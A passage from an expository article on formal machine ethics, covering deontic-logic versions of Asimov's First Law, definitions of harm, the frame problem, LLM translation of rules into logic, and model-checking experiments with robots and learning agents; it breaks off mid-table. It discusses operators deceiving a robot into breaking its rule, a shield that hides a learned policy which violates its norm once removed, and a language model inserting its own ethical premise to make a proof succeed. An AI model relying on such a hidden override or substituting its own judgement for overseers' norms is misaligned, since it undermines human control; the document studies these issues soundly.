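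The obvious fix is to add the robot's ability as a condition: if p would injure y, and x can see to it that p doesn't come about, then Ought(x, not-p). R1 is then no longer responsible for R2's deliveries or for past accidents. But the revised law requires too little. If H1 falls out of bed and it takes two robots to lift her, neither can guarantee that she gets off the floor, so neither has a duty to help. If R1 can call a nurse who comes nine times out of ten, it has no duty to call her. And a robot that lets its battery run flat escapes its duties, because ability in this logic means what an agent can do at that moment.

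The repaired law can still contradict itself. Suppose H1 and H2 are both choking, and R1 can reach either in time but not both. R1 can save H1 and can save H2, so it ought to save each. In this logic, it then ought to save both, which it can't do.

Another repair separates doing harm from allowing it. If p would injure y, the robot ought to see to it that it doesn't bring about p. "Bring about" must be the stricter, deliberative operator, which excludes whatever is already settled. With the plain operator, every robot brings about H1's past trauma and so breaks the law. This version drops the half of Asimov's law about inaction, so R1 could watch H1 choke without violating the revised law. It is also too strict about acts that injure in order to help. As *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) points out, a literal First Law stops a surgical robot from making the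 first incision. It also forbids a car to brake sharply before a collision, because the passengers would suffer whiplash.

Engineers can avoid these contradictions by ranking acts instead of imposing an absolute duty. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a robot that works near a person and some dangerous objects. When the robot predicts that the person will walk towards danger, its planner proposes points where it could intercept her. Under the First Law, one task is preferable to another if it keeps her further from danger. Some task is always at least as good as the rest, so the robot always has something to do. Engineers can verify that it picks the "least worst" task, but they can no longer prove that the person stays safe.

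### Two ways to write "if"

Most rules on a ward are conditional, and standard deontic logic (SDL) offers two ways to write them. Take the rule that if R2 gives the drug, it ought to record the dose. The engineer can put the obligation in the second half, give → OB record, or around the whole rule, OB(give → record). In English the difference is hard to hear, but different conclusions follow:

| Further premise | From give → OB record | From OB(give → record) |
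|---|---|---|
| R2 gives the drug | R2 ought to record it | nothing about recording |
| R2 ought to give the drug | nothing about recording | R2 ought to record it |
| R2 is permitted not to record | R2 doesn't give the drug | R2 is permitted not to give the drug |

The first row is the main reason Furbach and colleagues prefer to put the obligation in the second half. With the other form, R2 could give the drug without the prover deriving a duty to record it. In a countermodel, the only ideal world is one where R2 neither gives the drug nor records anything.

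But the preferred form oddly lets the prover infer a fact from a permission, as the last row shows. Suppose the hospital suspends paperwork during an emergency, and an engineer adds the premise that R2 is permitted not to record. The prover then concludes that R2 isn't giving the drug. If R2 is in fact giving it and the system has logged this, the premises contradict each other. The engineer should have put the exemption into the rule's condition: if R2 gives the drug and there is no emergency, it ought to record the dose.

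Engesser and Ciabattoni avoid some of these problems by treating "recording is obligatory, given that R2 gives the drug" as a basic sentence of its own kind. The duty follows when the condition is true, but the norm doesn't become true merely because the condition is false. A norm for one condition also doesn't automatically produce norms for narrower ones. But the inference in the last row still holds. If the norm is in force and recording isn't obligatory, it follows that R2 didn't give the drug.

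### Harm and the classification of acts

The First Law formula leaves "injure" undefined. According to *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), philosophers have tried many times to define harm, and all their attempts have run into difficulties. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) describes the counterfactual comparative account as the most widely accepted. On this account, roughly, an act harms someone if she would have been better off without it.

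This definition handles surgery well, since the patient would have been worse off without the incision. It does badly when something else would have caused the same harm anyway. Suppose R1 ends H1's life support, but another machine would have done so a second later. H1 is hardly worse off than she would have been without R1's act, so by this definition R1 has hardly harmed her. A code that used it would do little to stop two machines that were both about to kill her.

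The definition also doesn't specify what to compare an act with. *Counterfactual harm* asks whether allowing people to come to harm means harming them by inaction or failing to benefit them. If we compare the delay of H2's drug with prompt delivery, the delay harms H2. If we compare it with no treatment, the hospital has only failed to provide a benefit for a while, and the finance office could argue that the First Law doesn't apply.

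Harm also comes in degrees, but a classical prover works with statements that are either true or false. If pain is rated from 0 to 10, an engineer might count 4 or above as an injury. The prover will then treat the difference between 3 and 4 the same way as the difference between 0 and 10. Choosing the threshold is an ethical decision, though it looks like a definition in the code.

Specific rules about particular acts can reduce the reliance on general terms such as "harm". But the full classification of acts that Bringsjord and colleagues call for requires an ontology, an inventory of what robots and people can do on the ward. If there were 200 procedures, and ten yes-or-no facts that might matter to each, such as consent, pregnancy or allergy, there would be 200 × 2¹⁰, or 204,800, cases to classify. General rules cover many cases at once, but somebody has to find the exceptions.

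The same movement can also fit several entries, such as "R2 gives an injection" and "R2 gives penicillin to an allergic patient", so the robot has to look up the most detailed one.

### Which facts and effects to consider

A robot can have a perfect rule and still break it because it doesn't foresee what its action will do. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Gordon Briggs illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a robot's only ethical rule is that it must not knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. In a room with several towers, the robot correctly refuses an order to knock down a red one that belongs to someone else. The operator then steers the robot until it faces the red tower and tells it to go straight. The robot drives into the cans because nobody gave it the rule that driving into a tower knocks it down.

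A programmer can add that rule, but the red tower might also be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might fall on it. Every new ability, such as throwing things or repainting towers, creates more ways to break the rule indirectly. Repainting is a particular problem if the robot identifies a tower's owner by colour.

If the programmer wrote down every relevant effect, the robot would have the opposite problem of having too much to infer. Briggs takes this point from a fable by the philosopher Daniel Dennett about three robots. One misses an important effect of its act, another wastes time deriving irrelevant effects, and the last is too busy listing the effects it has decided to ignore. The frame problem, in its broad sense, is how to determine which facts and effects matter without examining them all.

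Logicians also use the name for the narrower problem of stating what an act leaves unchanged. If R1 turns H1 in her bed, H2's blood group stays the same, but in classical logic this doesn't follow unless the premises imply it. With 100 acts and 1,000 facts, a separate premise for each pair would mean up to 100,000 premises. A common solution is to write one rule for each fact that lists everything able to change it. This keeps the number of premises manageable, but each list has to be complete. If nobody listed "a power cut" among the things that stop a ventilator, the prover will derive that the ventilator is still running after one.

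The robots described by Bringsjord and colleagues would need all this knowledge before the ethical code could help. R1's gate might block any request labelled "end life support" but let through a request to unplug a cable for cleaning. R1 would need a premise about where the cable leads to connect the second request with H1's death.

### False and missing beliefs

People can also give a robot wrong facts, by mistake or on purpose. In Briggs's story, the operator next tells the robot that its sensor is broken and that the red tower is green. The robot believes this and knocks the tower down. The designers then make a version that trusts its sensors over the operator's word. The operator tells this version that the owner has given the tower away, which it cannot check with any sensor, and it knocks the tower down again.

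The designers finally make the robot stop believing an operator who has given an unethical order. This stops the trickster, but it also affects honest users. One forgets which tower is which, gives a forbidden order by accident, and can't explain the mistake because the robot no longer believes anything they say. Briggs suggests that the robot should ask whether the operator knows the rule, realises what the command will do, and still wants it done, though he concedes that a liar can answer these questions falsely too.

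On the ward, a false belief can lead the code to cause harm. Suppose R2 ought to give penicillin to any patient who has a certain infection and no allergy. H2 has the infection and is allergic, but a clerk has recorded that H2 has no allergy. The prover correctly derives from these premises that R2 ought to give H2 penicillin. The injection could kill H2, and a robot with no code might not have given it.

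Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic of October 2026 lets engineers write the robot's beliefs into the norms. A robot believes P if P is true in every world that it considers possible. It can't rule P out if P is true in at least one of them. A norm's condition can mention either. If H2 really is allergic, the different conditions for a ban on penicillin work out as follows:

| What R2 believes | Ban if H2 is allergic | Ban if R2 believes H2 is allergic | Ban if R2 can't rule out an allergy |
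|---|---|---|---|
| H2 is allergic | in force | in force | in force |
| nothing either way | in force | not in force | in force |
| H2 is not allergic | in force | not in force | not in force |

The ban in the second column is always in force, but R2 can apply it only in the first row, where it knows the condition is met. The rule in the last column protects H2 when the allergy record is missing, but not when the record is wrong, because R2 has then ruled out the allergy.

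The logic assumes that agents' beliefs are consistent and that agents know what they believe, but not that their beliefs are true. It also distinguishes being under a norm from believing that one is. If the ban in the last column is in force but nobody has told R2 about it, R2 is forbidden to give penicillin but doesn't believe that it is. If R2 believes that the ban exists and can't rule out an allergy, it follows that R2 believes the injection is forbidden.

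Engesser and Ciabattoni's language cannot express a duty to hold a belief, so a duty to find out about allergies must be written as a duty to perform an act, such as running a test.

### Translation by language models

People have translated rules into logic by hand for decades. In 1986 Marek Sergot and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act into a program in Prolog, a logic programming language. Language models can now do much of this work. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) uses a model to turn traffic rules into Prolog in four stages. The model identifies who does what under which conditions, describes the whole scene including facts that the rule leaves implicit, maps this description onto predicates, and writes the program. Describing the scene partly addresses the frame problem, since the model supplies background that a programmer might forget, but the model could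 also invent facts.

Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, tested how much the choice of logic matters. They gave 103 short problems to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1, both already old by then. Each problem consists of premises, a conclusion and an explanation that is supposed to connect them. Forty-seven are about bioethics, including 13 about euthanasia. The others cover obligation and possibility (24), default assumptions (17), common sense (10) and classical logic (5).

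For each problem the model translates the sentences into formulas, and software checks their syntax and consistency. The proof assistant Isabelle then tries to derive the conclusion. If it fails, the model sees the failed step and rewrites the explanation, up to three times. Farjami and colleagues ran this procedure with four logics:

- first-order logic, which has no built-in notion of obligation;
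- KD, another name for SDL;
- DDLE, which ranks worlds from best to worst and has conditional obligations;
- the logic of Carmo and Jones in a version from 2013, before its authors revised it, which separates what ought ideally to be done from what ought to be done now.

The table gives percentages, with GPT-4o first and DeepSeek second:

| Logic | Problems with a valid explanation | Bioethics problems only | Syntax errors |
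|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 39.8 / 42.7 | 12.8 / 14.9 | 2.9 / 3.9 |
| KD | 77.7 / 76.7 | 76.6 / 68.1 | 1.9 / 7.8 |
| DDLE | 51.5 / 60.2 | 38.3 / 53.2 | 12.6 / 16.5 |
| Carmo and Jones | 74.8 / 61.2 | 83.0 / 66.0 | 5.8 / 19.4 |

The paper prints one of these figures as 6019.0, but its results by topic add up to 62 of 103 problems, or 60.2 per cent. First-order logic did best on common sense, with 80 and 90 per cent against 50 and 70 for KD, though on only ten problems. It did badly on bioethics because it has no rule linking obligation to permission and none linking reasons to duties, so the model had to supply them.

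An explanation counts as valid here if the prover derived the conclusion from the model's final version of it. In one problem, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save their life. The premises are that one should respect autonomy and that promoting wellbeing is good, and the conclusion is that one ought to treat the patient. With the Carmo and Jones logic, GPT-4o added a sentence stating that the duty to promote wellbeing takes precedence when a refusal isn't autonomous, and the proof then succeeded. No valid explanation was found for this problem with the other three logics.

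The added sentence is sensible, but it is also the ethical judgement that decides the case. Farjami and colleagues state that they make no claim about how the cases should be decided, but a robot's overseers can't stay neutral. If R1's software used the same loop to look for a proof that R1 may end H1's life support, the model could add that saving five patients takes precedence over saving one. That addition would pass the consistency check unless the code already contained a rule against it. A hospital could use such a loop to find gaps in a code, but people would have to approve each new norm before it became a premise.

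### Checking a translation

Misreading a single word can change what a rule requires. In *PolicyKG* (2026), a small language model sorted 443 rules from institutional policies into obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and got 86.9 per cent right. It classified 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations, which the paper attributes to the ambiguity of "may". On the ward, this error would turn "R1 may end life support if a doctor authorises it" into "R1 must end life support if a doctor authorises it".

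A prover often can't detect such mistakes. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three formal versions of a theorem about continuous functions. One is faithful, one is false because it doesn't account for the empty set, and one is so weak that it is trivially true. The prover can prove both the faithful version and the trivial one, so a successful proof doesn't show which of them the model wrote. In a pilot study of graduate-level analysis, 19 per cent of a leading system's translations changed the meaning. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) found that other models asked to judge a translation catch obvious inventions but miss subtle changes to the premises.

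*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a way to check and repair translations of rules into formulas. A model turns a rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. A solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a model identifies the step that went wrong and repairs it. The paper tests this method on 150 Texas traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

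Without repair, between 45 and 67 per cent of the rules passed, depending on the model and the subject. The best combination, in which GPT-5.2 translated and Claude looked for the faulty step, raised this to 91 per cent for traffic and 95 per cent for wildlife. The rules that still failed after every repair often had exceptions, nested conditions, or thresholds that depend on something else. When a rule had an exception, as medical rules often do, the model sometimes restated the exception as a positive rule and then encoded the opposite of what the law meant.

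A rule can also pass when both formulas are wrong. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version lacks it too, and so does the second formula. An automatic comparison of the original rules with the English versions flagged about 16 per cent of the rules that had passed, but the comparison is unreliable on legal text, so this figure isn't an error rate. Amrollahi and colleagues also translated each rule on its own, although laws often refer to one another. They advise against using the results in medical devices or autonomous systems without expert review.

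Once the formulas are right, a solver has an advantage over a model that applies the English rules directly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that leading models answered all 43 questions about simple eligibility rules correctly, but could fail on exceptions to exceptions. In a section on spacecraft, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 right. When a model wrote the rules and a solver applied them, the answers matched the benchmark's formal rules in all 225 scenarios, in under a millisecond each. The benchmark scores answers against its own formal rules, so this result doesn't measure whether those rules capture what their human authors meant.

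In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that one can't simply give Asimov's laws to a robot and tell it to obey them. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) includes those laws, in plain English, among its hand-written constitutions for robots. Models can also draft the formulas that the 2006 method requires. But the First Law formula contradicts the logic of the ward even though people wrote it and followed the English closely. A model could find the contradiction and propose repairs, but the overseers would still have to choose between a robot that has no duty to call a nurse who might not come and one that may watch a patient choke.

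## Experiments with robots and learning agents

The proof that O* secures the best outcome on the ward assumes that the robots comply. Other researchers have tried to show that robots do comply, either by running the machine or by model checking. A model checker takes a description of a system's states and the steps between them, plus a property written in logic, such as "always, if nobody has authorised R1 to end the life support, the life support is on". It then works through every state the system can reach. If the property fails, the checker returns a run that leads to the failure, which serves the same purpose as a countermodel. Probabilistic model checkers also compute how likely the property is to hold.

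The result covers only what the checker searched, which may be the program itself or a simplified model written by hand. Neither includes the real floor, sensors or patient.

### A robot that predicts a fall

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested whether a robot could keep others out of danger by predicting what would happen to them. They used e-pucks, small and fairly simple mobile robots. Robot A had to cross a 220 by 180 cm arena to reach a goal, and a virtual hole measuring 60 by 60 cm lay in the way. A second e-puck, H, stood in for a person. H drove straight ahead and avoided obstacles, but it couldn't detect the hole.

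Every half second, A's "consequence engine" simulated about 30 actions that A could take next and looked ten seconds ahead for each. In the design, 0 means safe, 4 means a collision and 10 means a fall into the hole. A simplified example has four actions:

| A's action | Result for A | Result for H |
|---|---|---|
| ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| stand still | 0 | 10 |

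If H is equally safe whatever A does, A takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action with the least bad result for H. Here it goes ahead right and bumps into H, although two other actions would have kept A perfectly safe. The physical robots used a more gradual version of this rule, in which A added up scores that drew it towards its goal and, when the simulation predicted danger, towards the robot in danger.

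When A was alone, it avoided the hole in every run. When H was heading for the hole, A got in its way in every run, and H's obstacle avoidance turned it aside. The researchers then added H2, a second stand-in for a person, and H and H2 approached the hole from the same distance. A saved at least one of them in 19 of 33 runs (about 58 per cent), including 3 runs (9 per cent) in which it saved both. In the other 14 runs it saved neither.

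A failed in those runs because its engine favoured neither H nor H2, so it headed for both and reached neither. It succeeded in the other runs largely by luck, since small differences in starting position and timing sometimes made A detect one danger first. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for breaking ties because they thought it should be based on ethical rather than engineering considerations. That is reasonable when the question is whom to save, but almost any rule that made A commit to one robot would probably have saved more of them. A duty to save H or H2 lets A choose either, but A can fulfil it only by sticking with one of them for several seconds, and A made a new decision every half second.

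The successful rescues also depended on the set-up. A tracking system supplied A with the position of everything, and a laptop ran the simulations. The arena's layout was programmed in advance, so A couldn't have responded to a new obstacle. A's predictions were based on H continuing in a straight line at the same speed. H reliably turned away when A blocked it, whereas a person in a hurry might step around the robot. Even so, the experiment was unusual for its time. Three years later, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other project that had given real robots even limited moral principles.

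### The same design in a model checker

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the consequence engine so that a model checker could search it. The original was a Python program controlling robots in physical space, where the number of possible positions is unlimited. The new version was a Java program on a five-by-five grid with the hole in the centre, and the robot could move to any square in one step. Two simulated humans each had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole at every step. The checker, AJPF, runs the Java program itself along every possible path, so nobody has to write a separate model that might misrepresent it.

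The researchers used AJPF to prove that the robot always reaches its goal. They couldn't prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because a human sometimes falls in when the hole lies between the robot and the human, with no safe way across for the robot. They therefore proved a weaker property: if the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, it never comes to believe that this human has fallen in.

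They proved this for both humans, which is surprising, since the robot can't rescue two people who are on the edge at the same moment. The researchers attribute this to a coincidence in the grid's layout. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, the closest it could safely get to its goal. Whenever both humans were in danger, the hole then lay between the robot and the second human, so the condition about a safe path was false. The theorem is therefore true but never applies to the dilemma that A faced in the arena.

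With PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, the researchers also calculated how often each human falls. The first never does, and the second falls with a probability of 0.71875. This makes it possible to compare the grid with the arena:

| | Robots in the arena, 33 runs | Grid, calculated |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human or stand-in stays out of the hole | about 58% | 100% |
| Both stay out | 9% | about 28% |

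An overseer with only the grid figures would expect somebody to survive every run, but in the arena both robots fell in about 42 per cent of runs. Dennis and Slavkovik (2018), in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, attribute the discrepancy largely to differences between the two environments. On the grid, the robot can get anywhere in one step and the humans move at random. In the arena, A needs time to turn and drive, and the other robots approach the hole steadily.

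The most useful proof covers the engine without a grid. The researchers gave the engine four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human is in a collision, or the robot is. They used AJPF to check all 2¹⁶ (65,536) combinations. This proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will leave the human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. It also proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put the robot in the hole only if every alternative would put the robot or the human in the hole or involve the human in a collision.

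These results don't depend on the shape of the room, so they would also apply to an engine on a ward. But they concern only what the engine predicts. If the simulation wrongly predicts that H will stop in time, the engine can let H fall and the theorem still holds. The engine also evaluates only one action at a time, so it may take a step that seems harmless but leaves it with only bad options, as the robot did with its opening move to the far corner.

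### Choosing the least bad plan

A robot often has to compare whole plans instead of single moves. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, built an agent that does this and verified how it chooses. The agent is a BDI program, which stores explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Its designers assume that its usual behaviour is acceptable in normal conditions. The ethical part takes over in exceptional conditions, when the agent must rely on a planner whose plans nobody could examine in advance.

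Each suggested plan comes with a list of the ethical principles it would violate, and the principles are ranked. As Dennis and Slavkovik describe it, the agent prefers a plan that violates a lower-ranked principle to one that violates a higher-ranked principle. If two plans violate principles of the same rank, it prefers the one with fewer violations.

Suppose the corridor to H2's room is blocked, and the overseers rank avoiding injury first, delivering drugs on time second and privacy third. The planner offers R2 three plans:

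| Plan | Principles it violates |
|---|---|
| push past a visitor on crutches | avoid injury |
| wait for the corridor to clear | deliver on time |
| cut through two patients' rooms | privacy, twice |

R2 cuts through the rooms. It would do so even if the route led through ten rooms, because it compares ranks instead of adding up weights.

For the verification, Dennis and colleagues replaced the planner with a component that produced plans with random lists of violations. Model checking covered every combination and showed that the agent never chooses a plan when a better one is available. They claim only that the agent executes "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan".

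Both qualifications matter in the hospital example. If the planner doesn't generate the plan of calling a nurse to bring the drug, R2 can't choose it and may do something worse. If the planner has no information that the visitor is unsteady, it won't list a risk of injury, and R2 will push past her while still satisfying the theorem. Dennis and Slavkovik note that work in machine ethics nearly always assumes, usually without saying so, that the ethical component receives detailed and sometimes subtle information about the situation. They consider supplying this information an important open problem.

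### Filtering a game player's moves

Learning agents are harder to check because nobody writes their plans. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually settles on a policy that determines what it does in each state. In 2021 Emery Neufeld and co-authors attached a "normative supervisor" to an agent that had learned to play Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player can sometimes score points by eating ghosts. They prohibited their "vegan" Pac-Man from eating any ghosts.

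*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes how the supervisor translates the norms and the current state of the game into a defeasible deontic logic, and how a theorem prover called SPINdle checks for compliance. The agent must then choose a compliant move. This is much like the gate proposed for the hospital robots, except that it runs at every step of a fast game and the prover needs to consider only the present position.

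The supervisor controls Pac-Man's moves but not the ghosts'. If Pac-Man stands still, a ghost may run into him and get eaten. In Horty's terms, Pac-Man can't see to it that no ghost gets eaten, so the norm has to be restated as a rule about his own moves. The 2023 paper rebuilds the supervisor with a different reasoner, DLV, and adds a ban on Pac-Man stopping where a ghost could reach him. According to the paper, he may still eat one. The agent trained on 250 games, and the researchers tested the supervisor on 1,000 more, all from the same starting position.

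*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) also uses the supervisor during training, so that the agent learns to avoid violations. The game here is much smaller and has a single ghost, because most of the paper uses a simpler learning method that can't handle the full game. The norm is that Pac-Man must be benevolent at all times. Further rules state that he isn't benevolent if he eats a person, and specify what counts as eating the ghost. Eating the ghost earns 200 extra points, so the reward encourages what the norm forbids. "Benevolence" here amounts to a ban on certain moves on a small board. The prover can check that precisely, but an overseer who asked for a benevolent nurse robot would expect much more.

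Defeasible logic has more trouble with duties that must be carried out in a certain order. Dennis and Perea del Olmo, in *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, tried it on the case of Mrs A, an 88-year-old woman with severe anaemia who refuses further examination. Anaemia can affect judgement, so their program disregards the refusal and concludes that the doctor ought to obtain her consent, examine her, treat her and consult her next of kin. The program doesn't represent that the doctor has to obtain consent first, or that the duty to examine her depends on her answer.

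If Mrs A has also refused treatment in a living will, the program recommends nothing. The rule that protects her refusal is a "defeater", which can cancel a duty but can't create one. The doctor therefore no longer has a duty to treat her, but the program doesn't conclude that the doctor ought not to. A robot allowed to do anything not provably forbidden might still treat her. Dennis and Perea del Olmo value the logic's separation of exceptions from general rules, but they think it needs a better account of plans and time.

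### What a car's values oblige it to do

Engineers can check whether the goals they gave a machine already require the behaviour they want, instead of blocking its moves one by one. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) did this for self-driving cars, using Horty's dominance ought.

The researchers began with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Intel's proposal for how self-driving cars should behave in traffic. RSS obliges a car to avoid aggressive driving but permits it to drive assertively. After translating part of RSS into the logic, the researchers derived an unwelcome consequence, without building or testing a car: a car may help to bring about an accident without violating the rules. Overseers would want to know about hidden consequences like this before they adopt a code, so the result supports the claim that formalising a code can be worthwhile even if no robot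 ever runs it.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also wrote the first model checker for this logic and applied it to a published controller for highway driving. The checker determines whether a system has a given obligation. Because obligations in Horty's logic depend on the values of possible futures, the check shows whether the scores that the controller tries to maximise require the duty that the engineers had in mind. It doesn't show whether the scores are good, since a controller that gets high scores for forcing other cars off the road "ought" to do so under this logic.

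The paper also proves how some obligations change over time. For example, if you ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow and you don't go today, then tomorrow you ought to go. R2 would need this kind of reasoning if H2's drug were due at some point during the night and the first attempt to deliver it failed.

### Checking and correcting a learned policy

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adapted the approach to agents that learn. They changed the logic so that the best action is the one with the highest expected value, because that is what reinforcement learning aims for. They also added strategic obligations, which concern what an agent guarantees by following its best policy from now on.

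The second change fixes a problem with long tasks. Suppose R2's best first step is to drive to the pharmacy. That step doesn't guarantee that H2 gets the drug, because R2 could stop there. Under the older definition, R2 has no duty yet to deliver the drug, but it does have a strategic obligation to deliver it if its best policy takes it all the way to H2's bed.

To check a strategic obligation, the program:

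1. computes the policy with the highest expected reward;
2. deletes every action that this policy doesn't take;
3. asks Storm, a probabilistic model checker, whether the remaining system satisfies the formula.

Several policies may tie for the highest reward. By definition, the agent has the obligation only if all of them fulfil it, but the program checks only one. It could therefore return yes even though another optimal policy violates the obligation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas chose this for simplicity and explain that the program could be changed to test every optimal policy.

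The main example is a drone that carries hazardous biological material to a hospital in a strong wind. Each move has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding and otherwise takes the drone in a wrong direction. The drone gets 10 points at the hospital and loses a point everywhere else, so it learns to take the shortest route, which crosses a children's playground. The engineers want the drone to have at least a 75 per cent chance of avoiding the playground.

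The researchers correct the policy in small steps. They calculate which small change would most increase the chance of avoiding the playground, and which would most increase the expected reward. One method follows the average of the two directions. Another follows the first direction while the probability is below 0.75 and the second direction once it is above. The results were roughly these:

| Policy | Chance of avoiding the playground | Expected reward |
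|---|---|---|
| highest reward | close to 0 | 142 |
| corrected by averaging | close to 1 | just under 110 |
| corrected by alternating | around 0.75 | almost 120 |

They also tried blending the safest policy with the most rewarding one in a hundred proportions. None of the blends that met the threshold did better than the safest policy alone.

Alternating reduces the drone's reward by about 15 per cent. The loss is smaller than with averaging because alternating takes all the risk that the threshold allows, and a threshold of 0.75 lets the drone cross the playground on one flight in four. The safest policy would avoid the playground with a probability of 0.998. The algorithm can't determine what the threshold should be. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that in practice it should come from a risk analysis and reflect what the people affected are willing to accept.

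The correction changes the drone's policy but not its rewards, and in this logic the obligations come from the rewards. If the engineers ran the check again, its first step would compute the old policy, and the result would still be that the drone has no obligation to avoid the playground, even though the corrected drone does avoid it. Engineers should therefore have Storm test the corrected policy directly.

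A more complicated rule shows how easily a formula can miss its purpose. The engineers might let the drone fly over the playground if its cargo is first inspected at a checkpoint. The paper's formula for this rule is that if the probability of crossing the playground is at least 0.75, the probability of visiting the checkpoint must be above 0.9. Under this formula alone, an optimiser could choose a policy that crosses the playground on 74 flights out of 100 with no inspection. The formula also doesn't require the inspection to come first. The policy the researchers selected is safer because it meets the earlier requirement to avoid the playground at least three times out of four.

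Another experiment is relevant to filters such as the Pac-Man supervisor. The researchers generated 24 random 12-by-12 grids, with coins worth 5 points each, and required the agent to avoid all the coins with a probability above 0.75. While the agent explored, a "shield" blocked any action that would violate this requirement. Agents that learned only from the rewards behaved perfectly behind the shield, but without it their average probability of complying was below 0.2. A good filter can thus hide a policy that would break the rule once someone removed the filter, as the thieves do to the stolen robot in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's story. The alternating method produced policies that were much safer without the shield, though on average they levelled off slightly short of the threshold.

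The checker can handle fairly large systems. It took 21 to 25 seconds to check each obligation for which the paper lists a time, on a system with 50,000 states and more than three million transitions. The system was an approximation of a cart that balances a pole, compiled from recorded runs. The formulas concerned the pole's angle and the cart's position, so the experiment tested the checker's speed rather than anything ethical. A proof about such an approximation applies to the actual cart only if the recorded runs represent it well.

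### Moral reasons and penalties

Two more recent designs deal with rules that are incomplete or that an agent may have good reason to break. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, object that systems like the Pac-Man supervisor need a fixed set of rules that captures every moral complication in advance. Their design, GRACE, divides an agent into three parts. A moral module uses Horty's defaults to work out which types of action are permissible. A decision module, which may be a language model, chooses an action that serves the agent's goal. A guard blocks the action if its type isn't permissible. Outside the agent, a "moral advisor", such as a person or a committee, points out mistakes and gives a reason for each, which the moral module turns into a new rule.

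Their example is an imaginary therapy assistant. It starts with a rule to protect private data and a stronger rule to follow the patient's explicit wishes. The example then unfolds in two stages:

- A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Only the privacy rule applies, because the message reveals where the patient will be. The assistant may not pass this on, so it does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported the danger. The moral module adds a rule to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above privacy.
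- The patient sends the same message and asks the assistant not to intervene. The new rule now conflicts with the rule about wishes, and neither outranks the other. The moral module passes on both options as permissible, and the decision module chooses.

This arrangement makes the first mistake easy to find and repair, because anyone can see which rule was missing. But the assistant learns the rule only after it has left a suicidal patient without help. In the second stage, the most important decision goes to the language model, which the other two modules are supposed to keep in check. The guard can stop the assistant from calling the wrong number, but it has no basis for intervening if the assistant calls nobody. An obvious improvement would be to refer every unresolved conflict to the advisor, if the advisor can respond fast enough.

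Jahn and colleagues refer to two small implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and are developing a full version. They have not yet evaluated how reliably it follows its norms or how much performance it loses. They also acknowledge that the guard's test of whether an action is of a permissible type may be only probabilistic in some settings.

*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) starts from the opposite concern, that an agent on an urgent mission may have to break some rules. Breaking a rule carries a penalty of 1 to 3 points. In an emergency, the agent first minimises the time a plan takes and then the penalties. Otherwise it minimises the penalties first. A translator turns the policy into an answer set program, and a solver finds the plan. If the policy is consistent and unambiguous, the program always computes the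 best plan for the chosen order of priorities.

In one example, a self-driving car has to cross a small town:

| Mode | Steps | Time units | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|
| emergency | 4 | 30 | 15 |
| non-emergency | 6 | 67 | 0 |

The emergency plan takes a no-entry street and exceeds the speed limit on every stretch, but it still seems slower than necessary. The car drives two of the four stretches at 45 mph, which takes 10 time units each. By the paper's figures, any speed above 55 mph would take only 5 units and incur the same penalty, so the trip could take 20 units instead of 30. Unless the map limits the speed on those stretches in a way the example omits, the printed plan isn't optimal. The guarantee applies to the program as the engineers encoded it, and small differences between the encoding and the description are hard to spot.

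In an emergency, saving time takes strict priority, so the car would incur any number of ordinary penalties to save a single unit of time. Tummala and Inclezan therefore add an absolute ban on breaking the rules about pedestrians and stopped school buses. In one test, people were crossing the road on the shortest route. An earlier planner that only counted steps drove on, while the new one stopped, even in emergency mode. However, the ban covers only the rules it lists, so the car may still break the rule against speeding, which also protects people.

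In a simple building with nine rooms, the new planner took less than half a second, and the older one took two to four seconds. In the town, where the new planner also had to choose speeds, it took between 3.6 and 18.6 seconds, which would be too slow for a car that is already moving. The older planner took less than two seconds there. The penalties were only for illustration, and the researchers expect experts in ethics and traffic regulation to set the real ones.

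### Proofs about models, proofs about programs, and observations

These projects prove different things, and each proof needs a further premise before it applies to a real place:

| Design | What the researchers proved | Subject of the proof | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with two humans | The first human never falls | a model of a room | People and robots move as they do on the grid |
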